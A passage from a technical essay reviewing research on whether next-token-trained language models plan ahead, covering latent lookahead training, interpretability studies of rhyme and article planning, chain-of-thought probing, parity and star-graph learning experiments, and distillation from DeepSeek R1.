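Multi-token heads train a hidden state to predict several future tokens without giving the network extra steps to compute them. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) add such steps. At chosen positions, their model feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input, in place of a token. It repeats this for a set number of steps, and training scores the first of these latent steps against the next true token, the second against the one after that, and so on. The latent steps can all attend to one another, so the model can revise its first prediction using the later ones. The model writes a visible token only after completing these steps, and it takes that token from the first step.

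A 4×4 Sudoku shows why this could help. The row and column of one empty cell may allow 1 or 3, while a later empty cell can only hold 3. A model that works out the later cell first can rule out 3 for the earlier one and fill in 1.

Noci and colleagues trained two-layer transformers from scratch on four planning tasks. They compared latent lookahead with ordinary training and with "pause" tokens, which lengthen the input by the same amount but don't feed anything back.

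| Task | Latent lookahead | Pause tokens | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 93.5% | 86.0% | 78.0% |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 35.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Finding which of two points is connected to a start | 91.8% | 82.5% | 80.5% |
| Mazes | 21.5% | 19.5% | 18.5% |

The result for the larger Sudoku is the most convincing, with 92 more puzzles solved out of 400. The maze result is a difference of six out of 200, which could easily be chance. Depth alone doesn't account for the gains. An ordinary 32-layer transformer solved 80% of the small Sudokus, while the two-layer model with 15 passes, which takes about as much computation as 30 layers, solved 89%.

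Noci and colleagues also tested the extra computation and the added targets separately. When they kept the extra steps but scored only the last one, the model still outperformed one trained the ordinary way, so the computation helps by itself. Multi-token heads, which add the targets without the computation, stopped improving as the number of predicted tokens grew, while the full method kept improving.

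Adding the method to existing language models achieved much less. With four latent steps, OLMo 2, a 1-billion-parameter model, went from 38.0% to 39.0% on school mathematics problems, but it scored 37.9% with six. A smaller Qwen model gained at most 0.7 points on the same problems and nothing on Sudoku. Differences this small are weak evidence because Noci and colleagues ran each experiment only once. They suggest that ordinary large-scale pretraining may already have taught the models to look ahead implicitly. It is just as possible that the further training was too short to teach a new way of using hidden states, since pause tokens also help more when a model trains with them from the beginning.

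### Do four predictions make a four-token reasoner?

In the comments on the dialogue, habryka thought predicting four tokens at once enabled "cross-token optimization that currently isn't happening". A commenter disagreed because the method adds a training task and doesn't change how anyone uses the model.

The commenter is right about the tokens, because all four heads read and predict the true text, and the model's own first token is never an input when it predicts the second. In the earlier example with the helpful step S, the second head's loss doesn't depend on the probability the first head gives S, so training still pushes that probability towards 10%. Training a four-token reasoner would require scoring the fourth token after the model had written the first three itself.

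habryka has a better case about hidden states, though he overstates what is new. Multi-token prediction does put more pressure on each column to represent the future, but ordinary training already optimises across positions, through the 2,016 terms it includes for every 64 tokens of text.

Latent lookahead comes closer to what he was asking for. During training, the model takes its own hidden states as input, and because these are lists of numbers rather than sampled tokens, the gradient can pass back through them. Training therefore shapes the first latent step partly for its effect on later ones, which makes the model something like an n-step reasoner in its hidden states. Its visible tokens still have to match existing text. In the example with S, the model would still write S only 10% of the time, but it might do the equivalent work in its latent steps. If that raised its accuracy without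 S from 50% to 90%, its overall accuracy would rise from 54.9% to 90.9%, with no more of the reasoning visible in the text.

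## Do trained models look ahead when they choose a token?

Next-token loss rewards looking ahead whenever the right next word depends on a later one. English articles are a simple case. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use the opening "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the noun. Suppose such texts continue with "an accountant" 70% of the time, "a bookkeeper" 20% and "an auditor" 10%. The correct probability for "an" adds up the nouns that take it:

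P("an") = P("an accountant") + P("an auditor") = 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8

A model that ignored the noun and relied on how common the two articles are in English might give "an" a probability of 15%. Its expected loss on this token would be 1.55 nats, compared with 0.50 for the correct probabilities. Considering the likely noun improves the prediction of the present token, so a model can look ahead in this way and still be prediction-myopic and consequence-blind.

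Researchers have to look inside a trained network to find out whether it looks ahead. Getting the article right doesn't prove that the network has worked out the noun, since it may only have learned that "an" is common after words to do with finance. Rewarding a network for looking ahead doesn't guarantee that it learns to, either. In the star graph puzzles, the loss on the first step rewarded tracing the path to the goal, but ordinary training still didn't teach the network to do this.

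### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The researchers trained a substitute for part of the network, made up of 30 million "features" that often respond to a single recognisable thing, such as a word or a sound. They then traced which features activated which others, and checked the results by changing those features in the original model.

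Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its most probable continuation was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the first word of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated them. The researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme when it reached the end of the second line, where sound and meaning would both favour "rabbit".

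When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "a powerful habit", so the words before the rhyme changed as well. The "rabbit" features had been promoting comparisons, which led to the word "like". In another test, they suppressed both candidate words and added a feature for "green" from a different poem. This affected the last word only when done at the line break. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. For example, after a first line about moonlight that ended in "light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

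That line makes sense but doesn't rhyme. The 70% therefore measures how much these features affect the output when researchers manipulate them, and is weak evidence of how often the model relies on them without intervention. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the features they extracted may not capture every plan. They also say that their tracing method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to present successes. The couplet shows that a language model can choose a word several tokens early and write towards it, but one model and a few dozen poems can't show how common this is.

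### What probes and interventions can show

An easier method is to train a probe to predict something about the later text from a hidden state. If the probe succeeds, the hidden state contains that information, but the network may not be using it and may not have planned anything. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, although each step depends only on the last number.

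Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that probes alone would have been misleading about whether some large models look ahead. They trained probes on the hidden state at the line break of a couplet to predict the rhyming word about eight tokens later. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models they tested, these probes did clearly better than probes on the first word of the new line. Ma and Rui then replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, this produced the other rhyme in up to 63% of completions, depending on the layer, but it had almost no effect in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B.

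Replacing the hidden state at the last word of the first line did redirect the rhyme in those two models, so they seem to retrieve the sound from that word when they produce the rhyme. The information at the line break may be there only because attention collects information from earlier tokens. In Gemma, control of the rhyme passes from the last word to the line break around layer 30, and five attention heads (the units that perform attention within a layer) account for most of the transfer. The 63% figure is rough because it comes from five pairs of prompts whose rates ranged from 40% to 90%.

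Intervening on a hidden state at one position may have no effect even if the model stores a plan elsewhere, and an intervention can change the output without disrupting a plan. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in Gemma 2 2B while it wrote short programs. In one task, the model computed the n-th tetrahedral number with the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. When they suppressed a feature for "2", the model switched to a faulty recursive program before writing any of the formula. They count this as planning for the 2, and trace the plan back to the word "find" in the instructions.

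That starting point is doubtful. If the instructions followed the usual wording of such tasks, "find" came before "tetrahedral number", and the causal mask stops a position from reading later words. The hidden state at "find" then couldn't have contained a plan for this formula, so suppressing the feature probably disrupted something more general. Their example of a program that sorts a list by its second column has the same problem in a milder form, because the supposed plan is again for a single common digit.

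Steering at the last word of a couplet's first line is also ambiguous evidence of looking ahead, because it may only change which sound the network represents that line as ending in. If only the final rhyme changes, the model could have chosen it on reaching that word. The words before the rhyme are better evidence because they show whether the model prepared for it.

### Lookahead in models of different sizes

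Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the article task and found that larger models did clearly better. All of them got more than 80% of the "a" cases right, but the two smallest chose "a" even when the answer was "an". Only the 14-billion-parameter model also got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

Smaller models failed partly because they didn't use numbers they could calculate. In another task, the model had to choose between "is" and "are" to continue "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". Models below 14 billion parameters could calculate how many dogs remained but still produced sentences such as "there are 1 dog".

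Interventions showed that the planned noun influenced the choice of article. When Hanna and Ameisen switched off features such as the one for "accountant", models became less likely to write "an" where they had previously done so correctly. Multiplying these features by five where the models had failed sharply raised the probability of "an", even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither change had much effect on "a", which the models favour anyway.

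Much of the influence of the "accountant" feature on the choice of "an" passes through other features, including some that promote an article. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the feature instead raises the score of "an" directly, which could happen if the network represents the two words in similar ways. When they held all the other features fixed, so that the noun could influence the output only by this direct route, the effects became much weaker.

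Couplets also show a trend with size. Ma and Rui found that in Gemma 3, the probes' advantage at the line break over the next position grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. But a 70-billion-parameter Llama made no use of the line break, while Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, could steer the rhyme from there in the much smaller Gemma 2 9B, so architecture or training must matter too. A model can also rhyme without planning. Given the carrot couplet, Gemma 2 2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and Nainani and colleagues found that its features for "habit" mattered only when it chose the last word.

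### How much of the line prepares for the rhyme?

Hanna and Ameisen found that when Qwen3 writes a couplet, it starts the second line with little preparation for the rhyme. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching line ending make the model attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models produced a new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words before the rhyme also changed, but with the features still changed, the models were as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original words as after the altered ones.

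Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters and reached a more positive conclusion. To steer a model from one rhyme sound to another, they averaged its hidden states over 85 first lines ending in each sound, then added 1.5 times the difference to the hidden state at a single token. To check whether the model had chosen the earlier words of the second line to fit the rhyme, they removed the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to fill in the ending. For example, it might still complete "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick". Without steering, every model produced the original sound more often than chance. With steering, the new sound appeared about as often as the original had without it.

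The second test is probably more sensitive. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while they measured the effect of the earlier words, which could have hidden a small contribution from those words. Removing the first line takes away that push. However, the results could then reflect topic instead of rhyme, because a first line about a bird's wing may lead to a second line about singing even if rhyme plays no part. The steering results make this less likely, since an average over 85 lines should contain little about any one topic.

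The two groups agree more closely on where in the line the preparation happens. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry the rhyme into the second line, and these usually affected word choice only near the end of that line. Copying the heads' output from a steered run into an unsteered one reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering's effect in four examples. In the largest Qwen3 model they traced, Hanna and Ameisen occasionally found features for a specific upcoming word, such as one for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". Most open models seem to prepare a phrase of a few words, while Haiku's carrot couplet is an unusually clear case of preparation from the start of the line.

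### Looking ahead within a chain of thought

A chain of thought may run to thousands of tokens, which gives a model much more to plan. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of it the model plans in advance in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, first circulated as "No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought". Their method, Tele-Lens, trains a small network on the hidden states at each layer to predict the next eight tokens, the final answer or the total length of the reasoning. They applied it to 12 kinds of problem, using Qwen3-32B and a smaller model they had trained on these problems with reinforcement learning.

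In the Parity task, the model counts how often a digit appears in a list and outputs whether the total is even or odd. The Tele-Lens probe gave the correct answer a probability of about 50%, no better than guessing, until the model had counted the last digit. The probability then jumped to 97% in the smaller model and 94% in Qwen3-32B. In a task about whether two points lie on the same ring, the answer likewise became readable only after the model had written out a complete ring or path.

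On easier questions, such as common-sense ones, the probe could often find the answer in the first few tokens. Xu and colleagues call this a rough impression of the answer, because the probe was less accurate than the model was when it answered without any reasoning. Even so, when the probe was very confident, they could stop Qwen3-32B after five tokens and have it answer immediately. This skipped the reasoning on 16% of the common-sense questions and none of the Parity problems, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

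The probe could predict exact tokens only a short way ahead. In the smaller model, its top five guesses included the true token more than half the time for the next two positions, and accuracy then fell. Accuracy stayed higher for longer on tasks like Parity, where the reasoning follows a fixed pattern. Early hidden states were also poor predictors of how long the reasoning would be. They seemed to do better on Parity, but there the length of the reasoning depends on the length of the list, which the model has already read.

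### Why a rhyme is easier to foresee than a sum

These results don't contradict the couplet studies, because the tasks require very different amounts of computation. The sound of a rhyme comes from one earlier word, and "accountant" takes little more than a lookup. To produce the answer to a Parity problem in advance, the network would have to do the whole count within its fixed depth. Xu and colleagues found that their models did little better than chance on Parity and the ring task when they answered without reasoning. If a network can't compute the answer in one pass, the answer can't be stored at the start, even if it would be useful for planning.

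The number of tokens between a plan and its result therefore seems to matter less than the computation between them. Ma and Rui's control experiment supports this. On ordinary text, their probes did no better at eight tokens ahead than a baseline that used only word frequencies, but in couplets the probes could read the rhyme at about that distance. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar contrast in models trained for the study with next-token loss. What a model had computed before it began to write soon stopped being informative about its later hidden states on text from an artificial grammar, but stayed informative for much longer on path-finding problems.

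The measures also differ. Tele-Lens looks for exact tokens, but a model could have settled on its next step without having settled on the wording. If it were about to check its arithmetic, the next sentence might start with "Let me verify", "Checking" or "Wait", and a probe would have trouble predicting the eighth token. Xu and colleagues therefore have stronger evidence against a precise early answer than against a loose plan. They also used probes without interventions, so they would have missed a plan that their probe couldn't read.

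### What next-token loss had to do with it

Most of the models in these studies were trained further after next-token prediction. Haiku is a commercial assistant, Hanna and Ameisen's main results come from instruction-tuned models, and later training taught both of Xu and colleagues' models to reason at length. Such training may change how a model looks ahead. *ParaScopes* (2025), a paper on reading upcoming text from hidden states, mentions earlier work in which reinforcement learning from human feedback changed how models represent later text.

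The best evidence about next-token loss comes from base models, which Maar and colleagues tested alongside nearly all of their tuned models. They asked questions whose answers needed either "a" or "an" and steered the model towards a noun that needed the other article. Steering changed the article in the expected direction in all 23 models. It also changed the rhymes of base models, though it worked less well in two small ones that already rhymed poorly. Planning scores were generally higher in tuned models than in their base versions, and higher in larger models than in smaller ones.

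Nainani and colleagues similarly conclude from their programming tasks that tuning improves a planning ability the base model already has. The base version of Gemma 2 2B did as well as the tuned version when no planning was involved and worse when it was, but it still showed signs of planning. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports a weaker result for two base models of 1 and 2 billion parameters. Injecting rhyme features worked at the last token before the rhyming word but did nothing at the line break, which suggests that these small models chose their rhymes late.

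Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing may be one reason why planning appears only in larger models. A model that fails to foresee "accountant" incurs extra loss on only one short word, because the training text then supplies "an" whatever the model predicted. A small network can usually reduce its loss more by learning something else. Hanna and Ameisen expect more pressure to plan when a model has to continue from its own mistakes, as it does in reinforcement learning.

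### Which kinds of myopia the evidence concerns

The experiments on articles before nouns are direct evidence against cognitive myopia. Even base models with a billion parameters take the later noun into account when they choose the article, at least on easy questions. Tele-Lens shows that this ability runs out quickly when the later token takes many steps to compute, but a model that looks only a short way ahead is still not cognitively myopic.

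Prediction myopia depends on whether a hidden state holds information that its own prediction doesn't need. Haiku's two endings for the carrot couplet both start with "His hunger was", so the choice between "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break apparently made little difference to the next word. That looks more like pre-caching than breadcrumbs. But injecting "green" into other poems sometimes changed the first word of the line, so a planned rhyme can help with the present prediction too. Finding a feature also doesn't show which loss trained it. To learn that, researchers would have to compare models with and without myopic training, as Wu and colleagues did to measure the myopia gap.

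None of these studies tests consequence-blindness. A consequence-blind predictor would also write towards "rabbit" if it had learned from poets who do. The experiments measured whether a later word influenced an earlier one, but not whether the model raised the earlier word's probability above its true value to make later words easier to predict.

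## What does a next-token predictor learn from text that contains reasoning steps?

A next-token predictor can learn to write useful reasoning steps just by predicting text that contains them. It needs no reward for this, just as a predictor trained on poetry can write towards a rhyme without being rewarded for it. A student who multiplies 17 by 24 on paper writes down 340 and 68 so that she doesn't lose track of them. A model trained on notes like hers learns that such numbers come between the question and the answer. When it gets a new question, it writes numbers like these first and then uses them as input to predict the answer.

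How much a next-token predictor benefits from training on text that contains reasoning steps depends on which steps people write down, how often they do so, and whether steps that help a person also help a network.

### If every step is in the text

Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proved that for every function a computer can calculate efficiently, there is a set of texts recording the whole computation from which even a linear next-token predictor will learn the function. A linear predictor scores each possible token with a weighted sum over the earlier tokens and picks the token with the highest score.

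A predictor that scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of its inputs and picks the highest score can't directly compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. For bits x₁ and x₂, it can do so by first writing an extra token a, which is 1 if x₁ + x₂ is at least 2 and 0 otherwise. It then writes 1 if x₁ + x₂ − 2a is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. When both bits are 1, a is also 1, so the sum is 0 and the answer is 0. Each token needs only a weighted sum and a threshold, and picking the highest score supplies the threshold.

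The proof applies the same idea to any efficient computation, which can run on a circuit whose gates each compare a weighted sum with a threshold. The predictor writes one token per gate. Li and colleagues used a similar construction for transformers, but they proved only that a suitable network exists. Malach also proves that training finds a suitable predictor. Under teacher forcing, the predictor learns each step separately, given the true earlier results, and a weighted sum is easy to learn from examples. If a text has T steps and the predictor gets each one wrong with probability at most ε/T, it gets the whole chain right with probability at least 1 − ε. For example, a 1,000-step chain is right at least 99% of the time if each step fails at most once in 100,000 texts. This accuracy carries over to generation because the generated text is identical to the true one if no step fails.

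No efficient method can learn all of these functions from questions and answers alone. Malach points out that intermediate results don't remove the difficulty, because someone has to supply texts that contain all of them, which may be expensive or impossible. He calls the number of intermediate tokens a learner needs the length complexity of a problem, and it depends on how much the learner can do in one step. Suppose a learner has to determine whether an unknown selection from 50 bits contains an odd number of ones. If it combines k bits at a time, it needs roughly 50/k tokens, but it has to discover which bits to combine. There are 1,225 possible pairs and about 2.1 million groups of five, so leaving out steps makes each remaining step much harder to learn.

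Malach trained a four-layer network without attention to multiply four-digit numbers, using texts that spelled out nearly every step of long multiplication. The network got 96.9% of new problems exactly right, matching Goat, a 7-billion-parameter transformer whose training texts contained fewer steps. But a 70-million-parameter transformer trained on the same detailed texts as Malach's network got only 72% of the digits right, so the choice of network still matters when the training texts include detailed steps.

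Malach infers that if some computer program could achieve general intelligence, a simple next-token predictor could in theory learn to do the same from suitable data. That data would be very hard to get, since nobody could record the program's steps without already having the program.

### If only some authors show their working

Ordinary text sometimes shows the working and sometimes gives only the answer. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues studied this mixture in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), using a task simple enough to analyse. The model reads d random bits and has to give their parity, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. A share p of the training texts give the running parity after each bit, and the rest give only the answer. For the bits 1 0 1 1 0, the long version is "1 1 0 1 1" and the short version is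 "1".

The long version is easy to learn because each running parity depends only on the previous one and the next bit. The short version is extremely hard to learn because the parity of any 49 of 50 random bits carries no information about the parity of all 50, so a network that has found most of the solution still predicts the answer no better than chance.

Tsilivis and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on up to 12.8 million examples. The models soon learned the running parities but got nothing useful from the short texts. When sampled at their own probabilities, they wrote the long version with probability p and were right. Otherwise they guessed, and were right half the time. Their overall accuracy was therefore

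p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2

which is 62.5% for p = 0.25. The models showed their working exactly as often as the texts did, although it would have paid to show it every time. Tsilivis and colleagues attribute this to the loss being a proper scoring rule. It is the same pattern as in the earlier example with the helpful step S, this time in trained networks.

Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, does worse if p is below 1/3. The reason is clear from the probabilities of the three texts the model might write:

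| Text | p = 0.25 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Long version | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Short guess equal to the first bit | 0.375 | 0.30 |
| Short guess opposite to the first bit | 0.375 | 0.30 |

The long version always starts with the first bit, since that is the running parity after one bit. The top two rows therefore both start with it, and together they have a probability of more than one half. A greedy model writes the first bit and then has to choose between continuing, which has a weight of p, and stopping, which has a weight of (1 − p)/2. It continues only if

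p > (1 − p)/2, so 2p > 1 − p, so p > 1/3

Below that threshold, the model writes the first bit and stops, and it is right half the time. Above the threshold, it writes out all the running parities and is always right. Tsilivis and colleagues found the threshold in transformers and proved it for a simplified model made of linear predictors.

A quarter of the p = 0.25 model's samples contain a fully correct solution, but anyone who tested the model only with greedy decoding would conclude that it had learned nothing about parity.

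### How a little reinforcement learning changes the mixture

Tsilivis and colleagues then continued training with rewards for correct answers. For d = 50 and p = 0.25, greedy accuracy rose from chance to 100% after very few examples, while answer length grew from 1 token to 50. Three reinforcement learning algorithms gave this result, although one was unstable with some settings.

The simplest of the three, called STaR, shows why. The model answers many questions, the procedure discards the wrong answers, and the model trains on the rest with next-token loss. All the long answers survive, but only half of the short ones do. The share of long answers therefore rises from p to

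p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p/(1 + p)

One round raises p from 0.25 to 0.4, which is above the threshold. Each round doubles the odds, p/(1 − p), so the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of (1 − p)/p. Six rounds are enough if 1% of the texts show the working, and nine are enough if 0.1% do. Tsilivis and colleagues proved this bound for their linear model, with a reward that checks the working as well as the answer. They also proved that the procedure stays efficient for large d unless the share of long texts shrinks exponentially as d grows.

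This supports habryka's guess that a model could learn to restate its problem from a few hundred to a thousand examples, at least if the model already does so occasionally. But the reward mainly made the model use an existing skill more often. When Tsilivis and colleagues switched to reinforcement learning too early, the answers could grow longer without becoming correct.

This task is hard because it takes many examples to learn, not because it needs serial depth. A shallow transformer can compute the parity of any number of bits, because attention can add them up and a small network can then compute whether the total is odd. With 11 or 12 bits, next-token training eventually produced models that generalised well without reinforcement learning. With 50 bits, the same training would take an unreasonable number of examples. The running parities help by replacing one function that is very hard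 to learn with 50 easy ones.

Tsilivis and colleagues found similar behaviour in multiplication, which needs more depth. Small GPT-2 models that saw the working for a quarter of their five-digit problems got almost nothing right under greedy decoding, but improved rapidly with reinforcement learning. The threshold share of worked examples, above which greedy decoding shows the working, was close to one half instead of one third. This is probably because the short answers start with a special marker and the long ones with a digit. The first token therefore determines whether the model shows the working, and greedy decoding shows it only if more than half of the training texts do. With seven-digit numbers and working in 10% of the texts, the models did not learn the long method in any of three runs, so reinforcement learning had no correct long answers to reinforce.

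### When the useful steps come in the wrong order

In Bachmann and Nagarajan's star graph puzzle, the training text contains every part of the solution, but in an order that doesn't help. The path in the earlier example is "1 4 7 9". To choose the 4, the model has to trace the path back from its goal, 9, but it can look up each later point from the correct point before it.

Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. They trained models on 200,000 puzzles until the models fitted them perfectly. On new puzzles of the same size, the models did about as well as choosing one of the d paths at random. This was true of transformers trained from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba, which doesn't use attention. To confirm that the models used the shortcut, they inserted a random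 first step. In nearly all cases, except on graphs with many paths, the models followed the path from that step to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

Once the later tokens are easy to predict, the model can learn to trace the path back only from predicting the first step, and partly correct tracing doesn't improve that prediction. Suppose tracing back takes five lookups and the network could use any of ten rules for each. Of the 100,000 combinations, only the one with all five rules right predicts the first step better than chance. The short parity texts pose a similar difficulty.

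Even models trained from scratch learned the path when the texts gave it backwards, from the goal to the centre. Each point then comes just before the one it helps to predict. Bachmann and Nagarajan therefore see no conflict with Malach's theorem. The steps that would make the first point easy to predict are the reversed path, which the ordinary texts don't give before that point.

They conjecture, but didn't test, that the same thing happens with stories. A novelist may invent a backstory to resolve a conflict, although readers see the conflict first. A model could learn to write a plausible resolution from the conflict and backstory it has just read, without learning to plan the conflict around the backstory and resolution.

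### What later work found about the star graph

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced the failure and found that it remained when the model had to predict only the first step. Training on the easy tokens therefore doesn't help the model learn the first step, but it doesn't directly interfere either. Small transformers did learn the task in every run, with up to five paths, when the input listed the links of each path in order and gave the goal before the graph.

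A second paper, Frydenlund's *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), disputes the broader conclusion that next-token training is inadequate for planning. It shows that several small changes make the task learnable for ordinary transformers, even with shuffled links. The changes included hiding part of the true path from the model during training, using graphs of different sizes, and putting the goal partway along a path. In the example, a goal of 7 requires the model to trace back one link before it can choose 4, while a goal of 9 requires two. According to Frydenlund, such changes work because they give the model simpler versions of the problem to learn from. The original task is hard because it is too minimal to contain any.

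Frydenlund expects this problem to affect complex tasks much less. Ordinary text probably contains easy and hard versions of many kinds of reasoning, which supports his view. But all of his methods failed as the graphs grew, and he also warns against treating graph search as a stand-in for other kinds of search, a warning that applies as much to his reassuring conclusion as to the original pessimistic one.

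*Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (Trainin, Abend and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard transformers can learn the original task without such changes. The experiment used fresh puzzles throughout and scored the model's predictions of the graph description as well as the path, which is closer to how developers pretrain language models. The transformers reached perfect accuracy, but the number of examples they needed rose steeply with graph size, towards the experiment's limit of 50 million. Accuracy rose in two jumps separated by a long plateau. Trainin and colleagues think the models first learned to follow single links and later learned to combine them.

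They also trained diffusion models, which can fill in an answer's tokens in any order. These models needed far fewer examples because they filled in the path backwards from the goal. Ordinary transformers needed about as few when the training text also gave the path backwards.

Changing the training targets can help too. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) again found that ordinary training failed on the star graph. When a model was also trained to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they would appear, it solved puzzles with five paths of five points. A model trained to predict four tokens at once failed on the same puzzles. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) found that small transformers trained to predict two tokens ahead learned to reason backwards from the goal.

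The later work refutes the claim that next-token loss can't teach this kind of lookahead. The part of the original argument that survives is that a predictor may need millions of examples to learn a step that would be easy if the author had written down how they arrived at it.

A model also can't be relied on to discover a helpful order by itself. Frydenlund trained models to list the points of the path in any order before writing it out. Listing them backwards from the goal would have made the task trivial, but the models didn't find this solution, and only some runs learned the task at all. The training target gave equal weight to every point not yet listed, so the loss didn't favour the useful order.

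### How much thinking reaches the page?

Mathematical proofs often have the same structure as the star graph. To prove that f(x) = 7x is continuous, a textbook takes any positive number ε and then writes "let δ = ε/7". The writer found the 7 by working backwards from the last line, where 7δ must not exceed ε. The textbook shows only the finished proof, so a model has to predict the 7 before the lines that explain it. This proof is so common that a model can easily learn the pattern, but proofs that need an unusual choice are harder to learn.

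Such proofs illustrate habryka's point that human text omits most of the thinking behind it. In the same dialogue, dxu recalled AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that language models train on the "shadows" of our thoughts. habryka concluded that a model gets no feedback on how to reason wherever it thinks differently from a person.

dxu found this fairly persuasive but wasn't sure what it implied about ability. Training on incomplete records might teach a model a shallower kind of thinking. Or, if a model does well despite the missing steps, it may have developed powerful abilities internally that its training doesn't fully use.

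The experiments suggest that what a model learns depends on whether authors write a step rarely or never. Tsilivis and colleagues assume that the training data contain some correct and complete demonstrations, which they think is reasonable for text from the whole internet. If so, a model can learn the method from a small share of authors and will use it about as often as it appears in the data. Using it so rarely makes the model much less accurate, but a little further training can fix this. If no author wrote the step down, the model has to find it from the answers alone, as with the short parity texts and the first step in the star graph. habryka's objection is strongest for research problems, where authors usually publish the result and leave out the failed attempts.

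Even when people show their working, the steps can also be too large for the model. People skip whatever they can do in their heads, and a network may not be able to do the same things in one forward pass. Malach formalizes this with length complexity, the number of intermediate tokens a learner needs for a given problem, which is higher for weaker learners.

Tests on school mathematics by Tsilivis and colleagues give some evidence that human solutions aren't ideal for training a model. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the written solutions that accompany the problems, but kept the working in only 5% of the examples. Its accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained with all of the working. With reinforcement learning, it quickly caught up with that model, then overtook it while its own answers kept getting longer. By the end, its solutions no longer resembled those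 in the training examples. They suggest that the model first recovered the method in those examples and later drew on its original pretraining. They don't establish which part of the longer answers helped, so the gain may not come from steps that human authors left out.

### Learning from traces that worked

A model can also learn from text by another model whose reasoning was trained for correct results. DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 compared this approach with direct reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained R1, a very large model, with reinforcement learning, then used about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning traces from that work, to train smaller models by ordinary imitation. One of these was Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. DeepSeek also trained a base Qwen model of the same size directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps.

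| Test | Imitating R1's traces | Direct reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 72.6% | 47.0% |
| MATH-500 | 94.3% | 91.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 62.1% | 55.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.2% | 40.2% |

Imitation did better on every test, and by a wide margin on the hardest mathematics. The smaller model could learn from good lines of reasoning that a more capable model had already found, instead of having to discover them by trial and error.

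The loss in this kind of imitation still doesn't credit any token for its effects, but the training text comes from a teacher whose own training did. In the earlier example, a predictor trained on texts where 10% contain the helpful step S is right 54.9% of the time. If reinforcement learning has led the teacher to write S in 98% of its texts, a student that matches those texts is right 98% of the time. The student is still a one-token reasoner, but it writes S almost as often as a model trained for the final answer would.

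DeepSeek's comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from reinforcement learning itself, because R1 was also much larger than the student and DeepSeek filtered out traces with wrong answers. A fairer test of habryka's point would be to train two copies of one model on the same problems, giving one copy detailed human solutions and the other an equal amount of text by a reasoning model. DeepSeek's comparison also covers only one amount of direct reinforcement learning, and a longer or better run might have narrowed the gap.

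In the later results from *e3*, a model trained to imitate R1 gained about as much from longer reasoning as models tuned with reinforcement learning. This suggests that students learn at least some of the teacher's ability to use extra tokens, not just the form of its traces. But the traces reflect what helped R1, and a smaller student may fail at a step that R1 could do in one forward pass. Imitation alone wouldn't correct this, because teacher forcing supplies R1's correct result at the next token, so the student never has to continue from its own mistake.

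## Can a trained next-token model be sampled to favour good whole sequences?

A next-token probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the whole texts that the token could lead to. In the earlier made-up language, A has a 60% probability of being the first character because the ten texts that start with A have a total probability of 60%. An exact predictor takes all of these texts into account but outputs only their total, so A would also get 60% if it led to a single text with that probability.

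### Logits as sums over futures

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, compare next-token predictors with models that score whole texts. An energy-based model gives each complete text y a single score R(y), and the text's probability is

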